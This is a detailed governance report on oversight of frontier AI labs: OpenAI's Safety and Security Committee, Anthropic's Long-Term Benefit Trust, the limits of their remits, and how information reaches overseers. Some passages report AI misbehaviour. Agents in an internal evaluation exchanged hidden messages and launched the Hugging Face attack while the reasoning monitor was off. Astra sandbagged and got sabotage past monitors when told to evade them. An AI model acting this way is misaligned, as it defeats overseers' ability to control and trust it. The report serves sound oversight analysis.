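The verdict on clause 8 is the most serious and the hardest to assess. The coalition points out that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. This is good evidence of poor judgment but weaker evidence of a breach, because clause 8 governs what directors consider, and employees seem to have made these decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard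 about the warning signs before the attack.

The review's criticism of OpenAI's safety framework is easier to verify. As of September, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so the document still did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release that the risk thresholds would permit. The omission doesn't remove the power, but an employee who relied on the framework might not know about it.

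The coalition also doubted that the SSC had enough staff and listed the Foundation's access to OpenAI Group's personnel and resources as another potential breach.

OpenAI describes the SSC's role more favourably. The Foundation said when it announced Christiano's appointment that the SSC "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI", and it credited the attorneys general with strengthening the arrangements. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's direction, that nobody had pushed back when the SSC used its authority. OpenAI also says the SSC is overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

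In the same trial, however, Taylor testified that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not really see the Foundation as an overseer. His answer may mean less than that, because the question was about research staff and OpenAI Group does carry out the everyday safety work. Still, the description was odd coming from the chair of both boards, since the Foundation's safety committee can overrule OpenAI Group on a release.

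The more recent *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, leaves similar doubt about whether the SSC must approve every major release. It says that an internal advisory group "may" review the company's determinations and that the SSC may oversee them. OpenAI could have used a firmer word if the committee's approval were required.

### The annual report

The first annual report should have settled some of these questions. OpenAI had not published it by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, and there is no clear sign that it has done so since. Clause 17 gives no exact date, but the restructuring closed in late October 2025, so a report still missing in December 2026 is probably overdue.

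Even if the report had been on time, it might not have revealed much about the SSC. OpenAI Group writes the report, and clause 17 requires only that it "demonstrate" progress toward the mission. The clause doesn't mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include how the SSC learned of safety incidents, when it had used its powers, and whether it had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon, but OpenAI could leave out all three and still comply with the clause.

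## What may Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust decide?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors, but it has no disclosed power to stop a model release and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. For the trust to stop a release, the directors it elects would have to agree with it and then win a board vote. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release but does not choose OpenAI's directors.

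### From the trustees to the chief executive

The LTBT, a purpose trust, acts through its single Class T share. If the trustees couldn't persuade the board to delay a dangerous model, they could use the share to remove the directors they had elected and choose new ones. The new directors could vote to delay the release, and to replace Amodei if he refused to comply.

The trustees can't tell the directors they elect how to vote, because all directors owe legal duties to the company and its stockholders. The trustees also have no say over the remaining directors. Amodei is one of these, so he could lose his job as chief executive and still sit on the board.

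In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to concentrate on long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions. One such issue was whether the company's leaders had enough incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market. Anthropic did not design the trust to review individual models. The trustees' power to remove directors might make directors more careful even if the trustees never use it, although outsiders would find this influence very hard to detect.

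After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The trust can remove a chief executive only through the board, so if Israel meant that Anthropic's directors would never dismiss one suddenly, the trust would be weaker in an emergency than its legal powers suggest.

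### Can the trust block major decisions?

Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the trust receives advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This gives the trustees a chance to object or replace directors before the board acts, but the board doesn't have to wait for their agreement. Some press reports credit the trust with a stronger power than earlier descriptions support. For example, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions.

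Before the stock-market listing, the trust could clearly block one way of abolishing its powers, the conversion of its Class T share into ordinary stock. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the certificate required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stockholder for this conversion.

The trust may have gained other powers with the listing. NDTV Profit, citing the prospectus, reports that the Class T share "generally" carries no vote on other shareholder matters, which leaves room for exceptions. Even a veto over some of those matters would not let the trust stop a model's release, because shareholders don't normally vote on product releases.

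### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, according to a report that day by Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Its prospectus sets out five classes of shares. The table combines accounts by Financial Express and NDTV Profit with a close reading by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
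|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders control | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

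Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four co-founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes. Issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' 50.1% of voting rights. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

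The Class F votes also count in elections for the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to Bilanz, so the founders can effectively choose the other three. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three. Public investors now have votes but can't outvote the founders for any seat.

Nasdaq classifies Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. That exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement that its nominating and corporate governance committee consist of independent directors. Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, on that committee, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

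The balance will change again if most of the co-founders leave and the Class F share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, because no founders' bloc would oppose it. But shareholders of a Delaware company with a staggered board can normally remove directors only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the certificate provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate didn't preserve the trust's removal power, the trustees might have to wait for directors' terms to expire.

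### Who wins when one of the trust's seats is empty

Anthropic phased in the trust's power to elect directors. In 2023 the trust was due to elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. In a later review of the trust's progress, Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered the question of whether it really elected a majority with "Kinda". By October the trust had only three directors on the board, according to loops:

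- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House
- Vas Narasimhan

The trust's fourth seat was empty. Dario and Daniela Amodei held the two seats that ordinary shareholders elected, and Yasmin Razavi held the investors' seat. If the board split evenly, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

Suppose the managers ask these six directors to approve a release, and the trust's three directors vote against it while the other three vote for it. Under the usual rule, the tied motion would fail and the release would have to wait, but Anthropic's rule would let Amodei break the tie and approve the release.

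If the managers already have the authority to release the model and the trust's directors propose a delay, the vote is again three to three, and Amodei can defeat the proposal. The managers win both votes, although the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board.

A motion to dismiss Amodei would also fail at three to three, even without his extra vote. If he recused himself because of his conflict of interest, the trust's directors would win three to two.

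The trustees could solve this problem by electing a fourth director. Even with this full set of trust-elected directors, all four would have to vote together to win, since a single defection would give the other side a four-to-three majority.

These calculations use the certificate as it stood before the listing, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again. If the tie-break is gone, three trust-elected directors could block board approval but still could not make the board act. Their power would then depend on which decisions need the board's approval. In late October there was no sign that the trust had filled the vacancy.

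### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company published its prospectus. The committee looks like an obvious candidate for the one that Anthropic promised to designate under the White House Accord. The trust elected both members and can remove them from the board, so the committee should be fairly independent of the managers.

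If the board has not given the committee the power to stop a release on its own, the committee would have to take the matter to the full board, where its two members would need one more vote to tie and two more to win.

Neither Narasimhan nor Liddell is an AI researcher, whereas the SSC includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its products are safe before selling them, which is useful experience for overseeing a safety process. Both would probably still need help to judge a disputed test result.

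### What the trustees may know

A separate agreement with Anthropic lets the trustees request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding effort that clearly outweighs any benefit to the trust.

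If the trustees asked for the full results of a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, neither of those reasons would seem to justify a refusal. Anthropic would have a better case for withholding a customer's conversations with the model, even if they revealed a dangerous use. The agreement isn't public, and it is unclear who would settle a dispute.

On paper, Anthropic's trustees have a broader right to information than the SSC's chair at OpenAI, who receives only what OpenAI Group shares with its directors. The trustees can ask for material that Anthropic's directors have never seen. But this right depends on knowing what to request, and trustees who had never heard about a worrying experiment would be unlikely to ask for its results.

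CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, but this doesn't mean the leaders have to ask for advice. The main duty to consult that Morley and colleagues describe falls on the trustees, who must consult the company on certain key matters, including the appointment of new trustees.

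Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the board approved changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. If the current version keeps that rule, the trustees should hear about a proposal to loosen Anthropic's safety requirements before it takes effect. The board could still adopt it over their objections, and the trustees would then have to decide whether the change was serious enough to justify replacing directors.

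### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who led the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who led Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center
- Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Zach Robinson, who was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity

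Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They hold no financial stake in the company. The short terms let the trustees quickly replace a colleague who performs poorly, but might also make it easier to remove one who disagrees with the others.

Shah is the only original trustee left. Bahl and Robinson left when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in early 2026, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The trust has also added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chair. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the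 trust*, reported his appointment and expected the listing to put more pressure on the company's unusual structure.

thezvi thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership supports that view, since no current trustee has Christiano's background in AI alignment. This may matter less than it would for the SSC, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions have experience of that. It matters more if they have to decide within days whether the directors are wrong about a model.

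### Who can change or end the trust

The trust agreement is unpublished, and loops notes that the trust has no duty to make public filings about it. The best description of the amendment rules comes from Morley and colleagues, writing in 2023. They describe three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to it, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
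3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, without the trustees' consent.

The second route has presumably closed now that the trust can elect a majority. The third matters most for the trust's independence. Fortune (2026) describes an academic paper that favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust. loops found nothing in the certificate that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

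The required percentage of votes is also unpublished. It rises as the trust gains power, but "supermajority" could mean two-thirds or nine-tenths, which would give very different levels of protection.

The listing has probably changed who could use this route. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 75% of general votes. Outside investors could not reach it alone, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9%. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. Their own Class A shares would supply some of those votes.

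Anthropic may count the votes differently. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This arrangement protects the trust from investors who care only about profit, but much less from founders who want to override the trustees.

Anthropic can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public. If the trustees did nothing while Anthropic released a dangerous model, the people entitled to sue them might be the ones who expected to profit from the release. At OpenAI, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can at least enforce the commitments the company made to them.

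### Is the trust weaker than it looks?

Critics argue that an oversight body deserves little confidence when its terms are secret and shareholders may be able to rewrite them. Anthropic and its lawyers have a reasonable defense of letting shareholders change the terms. The trust was a new kind of institution, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. If nobody could amend the trust, the company might be stuck with trustees who were incompetent or had lost sight of its mission. The supermajority needed for amendments rises, which is meant to make changes harder as the technology becomes more powerful.

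This power may also be safer with the founders than with outside investors. They have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens their motive to put profit first. But even a founder who isn't greedy might endanger the public if he sincerely believes his company has to release a risky model to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The trust would be most useful if it could stop such a release.

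The trustees might still win a confrontation at first. They could replace directors quickly, and the new directors might delay the model while the founders gathered the votes they needed from some of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees or its other shareholders. But if the founders won their vote, they could take away the trust's powers before the next dispute. Trustees who foresaw this might prefer to compromise.

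People may also disagree about what the trustees should protect. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* argue that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when that benefit becomes costly. A trustee could find it hard to prove that a profitable release violated such a broad mission.

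Anthropic's case for flexibility does not explain why the trust agreement is secret, because the company could publish it, with personal details removed if necessary, without changing any amendment rule. Even publishing only the supermajority percentage and whose votes count towards it would let outsiders work out whether the founders and their employees could overrule the trustees in practice.

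## What may an oversight body review, and what is left out?

An oversight body can use its powers only within its remit, meaning the subjects and decisions it may review. Suppose a committee can veto releases, and managers want to give a new model to the company's own engineers. Nobody outside the company will use the model, so the managers don't class this as a release and the committee can't veto it, however dangerous the model is. A trial with 50 customers might also be exempt if the company calls it a test.

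Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is less exposed to this problem, because it acts through directors, whose authority covers the whole company. The remit matters more for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose powers apply to particular kinds of decision.

### Five kinds of carve-out

A carve-out is a matter that an oversight body does not review, either because the rules exclude it or because it never reaches the body in practice. Safety frameworks also have carve-outs, which affect overseers who rely on those frameworks to decide what to check.

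- **Stage:** Some rules apply only late in a model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, mainly covers models that people outside OpenAI can already use.
- **Product:** Meta's Oversight Board rules on users' posts, so it has no say over the release of Meta's AI models.
- **Customer:** A company may offer some customers a more powerful version of a model. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work with its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. A committee that reviewed only the public version would miss the more dangerous one. Military contracts raise the same problem, often with added secrecy.
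- **Subject:** Safety committees usually leave commercial strategy to managers and the full board. But a commercial decision to launch models twice as often could also halve the time for testing each one.
- **Timing:** Overseers may see a plan only after the company has announced it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for armed drones in schools in 2022 before its ethics board had reviewed that use.

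### What counts as "safety and security"?

In OpenAI's 2025 agreements, the phrase "safety and security" determines which of OpenAI Group's actions the SSC has a right to approve and when the directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI hasn't publicly defined the phrase, so outsiders don't know what the committee can approve in practice.

The California Attorney General's memorandum gives mixed evidence about how far the remit extends. The directors' duty covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", which could include almost anything the company does. The SSC's approval right relates to processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The word "development" suggests that the remit includes training and internal tests, but "processes and practices" suggests that the committee approves general rules for tests rather than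 each test.

The SSC can also require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". OpenAI Group's lawyers could argue that this makes halting a release the strongest measure available, so the committee cannot stop a training run. The committee's lawyers could reply that the clause allows a short pause in training because that is milder than blocking a release.

On a narrow reading, the SSC reviews only decisions to release a model. On a broad reading, it reviews any decision that could substantially change the risk from OpenAI's models, including decisions about who uses them. Three cases illustrate why the choice of reading matters.

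The first is an internal test of an unreleased model, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages since May, and OpenAI acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on the evaluations involved. Under the narrow reading, the committee had no say over the test. Under the broad reading, it could have insisted on monitoring and stronger isolation before the test began. The broad reading seems better here, since the approval right mentions development and the test did serious harm without a release.

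The second case is OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the SSC reviewed it. On the narrow reading, supplying the armed forces with a model the committee has already cleared is just a sale. On the broad reading, it is a new deployment, because soldiers may use the model for riskier tasks than other customers do, perhaps on classified networks where OpenAI's staff can see little of how the model is used.

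The contract's terms could matter even on a fairly narrow reading. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy, calls for a new assessment if customers' use of an existing model changes so significantly that the old assessment is no longer suitable. Its examples include letting customers train the model further and releasing the weights. If the Pentagon gets either, the company should probably reassess the risks. But the framework concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Reviewers using it could establish whether a military model was likely to help with a cyberattack without considering whether the army should use it to choose targets.

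OpenAI's managers also have a financial reason to call such a contract commercial. If it counts as a safety and security issue, OpenAI Group's directors cannot use profit for stockholders as a reason to approve it.

The third case is a design change that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and developers use software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or sabotage. A new design might make a model cheaper and more capable but leave less of its reasoning readable. Not For Private Gain mentioned a rumour that Astra used a technique with this drawback.

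OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not attribute this to a change of design. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI counts this as evidence of better alignment, although Astra might also have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor.

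On the narrow reading, the SSC would consider this trade-off only when the finished model was ready for release, when reversing the design could require expensive retraining. On the broad reading, it could object before training began. But almost every design choice affects safety a little, and the committee can't approve them all. A reasonable compromise would be to send the committee only changes that could seriously weaken a safeguard the company already relies on.

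### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that it includes practices that go beyond the law.

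| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Covers important agents that only staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
| Training | Requires OpenAI to halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Allows risk assessment during development, but has no rule on when to halt |
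| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a launch warrants this and suitable testers are available | OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input |
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation of the public | Left to other company policies | Included, but OpenAI is still working out how to assess it |

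The Preparedness Framework's highest capability level, "Critical", is for models that could create a new kind of severe threat. Models one level down, at "High", already need some safeguards. For example, OpenAI must protect against misaligned behaviour before it internally uses a model with High hacking ability on a large scale.

The newer framework is weaker on internal use. If an employee misused an unreleased model to plan an attack, the incident would probably fall outside the framework's risk assessments, because the model hadn't evaded anyone's oversight. An incident like the Hugging Face attack is more likely to be covered, but the words "in some cases" leave OpenAI plenty of discretion.

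The Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework differ less on outside testing than Not For Private Gain's criticism suggests. Under both, OpenAI decides whether a model needs outside testing. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to arranging that testing where feasible, while the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require any.

The newer framework covers smaller disasters and more subjects, so calling it "watered-down" is also unfair in that respect. OpenAI lists the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring among the signs of a higher risk of losing control of a model, although it describes most of those risk levels as exploratory.

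Still, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's law, so the state can seek penalties if the company breaks it. The state probably can't do so for promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development.

### Revisions since August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, after early evidence that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to change the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment. Two weeks later, it classified Astra as Critical without having published the revised framework.

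In the meantime, OpenAI had paused some training, isolated risky work from the internet and begun monitoring all use of Astra with software tools. It had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use. These measures cover much of what the narrow reading would leave out, but OpenAI described them in blog posts, which it can replace more easily than a safety framework.

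OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, went further and argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, and in November it published an account of its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. By December, there was no clear sign that it had revised the Preparedness Framework itself.

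None of these announcements shows that the SSC can stop a training run. When OpenAI explained in September why Astra was safe enough to release, it didn't mention the committee.

### Who decides what falls within the remit?

If it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes the final decision. According to OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can also make decisions without the group. Company leaders therefore decide whether their own plans need a safety review under the framework.

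That doesn't legally limit the SSC, which has its own authority to review decisions and demand reports. But if the committee depends on the company's review process to learn about new models, it may never hear about a model the advisory group considers exempt.

Under the California memorandum, if the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group disagree about what staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. The memorandum has no similar rule for disagreements over what counts as safety and security, though the unpublished contract between the two organisations may contain one.

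The right to interpret a remit can matter as much as its wording. Suppose one committee may review "all actions relating to safety", but the company's managers decide which actions qualify. They could classify a defence contract as commercial and never send it to the committee. Another committee may review only "releases", but it decides what a release is. It could reasonably include giving the model to the Pentagon, or perhaps to thousands of employees. The second committee has the narrower remit on paper but might review more in practice, if it hears about these plans.

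### The case for a narrow remit

A narrow remit makes the workload manageable. The SSC's members are part-time directors and may have no staff of their own. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's employees examined research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. A committee of about five people could not do that and still study the evidence on major releases. OpenAI similarly says that it set a high threshold for harm in the Preparedness Framework so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

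Some decisions also have to be made quickly. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Waiting for a committee to approve the pause would be dangerous, although it might make sense to require the committee's approval before the activity resumes in serious cases.

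Finally, a narrow remit makes it clearer who is responsible. If the SSC had to approve every experiment, managers could blame the committee when one went wrong. The committee might also be reluctant to criticise an experiment it had approved.

These are good reasons to leave routine decisions to staff, but they don't justify excluding all internal use or all military customers. The SSC could approve the rules for internal tests and review only the tests that depart from them. Defence contracts are occasional, so reviewing them would add little to the SSC's workload.

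## How do overseers learn what is happening inside the company?

Most of what an oversight body knows about a company comes from the managers it oversees. Its members usually have other jobs. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the committee's other members are part-time too. They don't have time to read every test result, so they read summaries, often written by people who want the model released.

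Bad news can fail to reach overseers even when nobody lies. An engineer who has patched a security hole may think the problem is over. Her manager may have one page to cover twelve projects and leave it out. An executive may prefer to wait until he can present the solution along with the problem. Each decision is fairly reasonable, but together they can leave the overseers with a much more favorable impression than the engineers have.

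Suppose bad news must pass through three layers of management to reach the committee, and each layer passes on 80% of what it receives. The committee then hears 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of it. The 80% is invented, but the losses multiply whatever the number is. If overseers need three separate warnings to see the pattern that reveals a danger, the chance that all three arrive is about 13%.

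If the committee also has one direct source, such as an investigator who learns about half of all problems by talking to staff, it hears about 76% of the bad news. Managers still pass on 51%, and the investigator adds half of the remaining 49%. The chance of hearing all three warnings rises to 43%. Adding the investigator therefore helps slightly more than making every layer of management 90% reliable, which would bring the total to 73%.

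This calculation assumes that the investigator and the managers miss different things. If the staff haven't recognised a problem, talking to them adds little. But a direct source may also improve the managers' reports, because an executive who expects the committee to hear about an incident anyway has less reason to leave it out.

### Rights to information

An oversight body can learn more about what is happening inside the company if it has information rights, which entitle it to reports, documents or access to people. Each of these rights has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

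| Right | What the overseers gain | How they can still miss something |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reports | A regular account that they can compare with the last one | Managers choose the contents, and news may wait months for the next report |
| A deadline for reporting incidents | News while they can still act on it | Staff may not classify an event as an incident |
| Access to documents | The test results and logs behind a summary | They have to know what to ask for |
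| The right to question any employee | Doubts that nobody wrote down | Employees may fear for their jobs |
| An observer seat | The papers and discussions that directors get | Managers may have left the directors uninformed too |
| Their own investigators | People with the time to follow up a vague worry | Investigators need money, expertise and access |

A reporting deadline works best when staff need little judgment to tell whether it has been triggered. If the rule is "Report serious incidents within 24 hours," staff must decide what is serious, and the committee may exist because they can get that wrong. If the rule is "Report within 24 hours whenever a model reaches the internet without permission," they only have to notice that it happened.

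An oversight body may receive more incident reports than it can investigate. California Attorney General Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A committee of about five part-time members couldn't investigate 80 incidents, but it could read a short entry on each and ask about the ones that looked alike.

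How much a committee learns from questioning employees depends heavily on who picks them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that when OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November 2026, it could in many cases choose which staff they spoke to. A committee that accepted this condition would hear mostly from people whom managers trusted. Employees can also approach a committee unasked, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* about a week after OpenAI dismissed them.

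The SSC has some of these rights, including briefings on major releases and an observer seat for its chair. But the California memorandum sets no deadline for telling the committee about incidents, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff who could investigate for it. The unpublished contract on the SSC's approval right may include stronger terms.

Information rights are stronger when overseers can also hold up a decision. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that, besides formally requesting two delays, the SSC had many times asked for more information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. Managers who want to launch on time therefore have a good reason to answer fully. They have less reason to hurry if the committee asks about an internal experiment that doesn't need its approval.

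### What OpenAI's board knew in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then one of its directors, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's courtroom notes (2026). It didn't surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She said this led her to believe that the chief executive, Sam Altman, "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she cited the launch as one example of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

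OpenAI has a reasonable defence on ChatGPT. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's brief removal in November 2023, replied to Toner in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Directors don't normally approve every product, and few people at OpenAI expected this one to become so popular. Even so, the company could have sent the directors a short email on the day of the launch, when people on Twitter already knew about it.

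The claims about safety approvals are more serious. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of their most capable models. Its members came from the companies that wanted to release those models, so it was an internal control rather than an independent overseer. OpenAI's directors needed to know whether managers were complying with it.

The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman, that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

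Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's clearance. Hagey reports that nobody mentioned this during a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's directors, and that one director learned of it afterwards when an employee stopped them in the hallway. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed to *The New York Times* that it had, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

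Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the court that the launch in India was a sign that the company wasn't upholding its safety processes, according to Courthouse News. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the launch as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman.

The former directors also complained about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sarkari Forms, Tasha McCauley, who served on the board with Toner, testified that Altman wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department had said the model didn't need a safety review. Hagey writes that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so. Sarkari Forms places the model's launch in India, but Hagey treats the Indian test and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as separate episodes, and the model came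 out about a year after the test.

The truth about the approvals came from sources other than the official account. Toner asked for proof, an employee spoke to a director, and Murati questioned the lawyer. The directors controlled the company, so they could have demanded documents on the Indian test too, but they had no reason to ask about a test they had never heard of. An observer seat like Kolter's would not have helped either, because an observer at that six-hour meeting would have heard the same things the directors heard.

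McCauley testified about concerns that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also reports that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted to remove Toner. This is a different problem from withholding information, because part-time directors can make up for some of their ignorance by pooling what they know, but only if they can trust what they hear about one another.

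Altman said in 2024 that he disagreed "very significantly" with Toner's recollection of events. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested to Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

OpenAI's fuller reply relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the company summarised in March 2024. The review found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. That finding is consistent with the directors having received false information about safety approvals. Directors who receive such information may well lose trust in the person who gave it to them, whether or not they think the product is dangerous.

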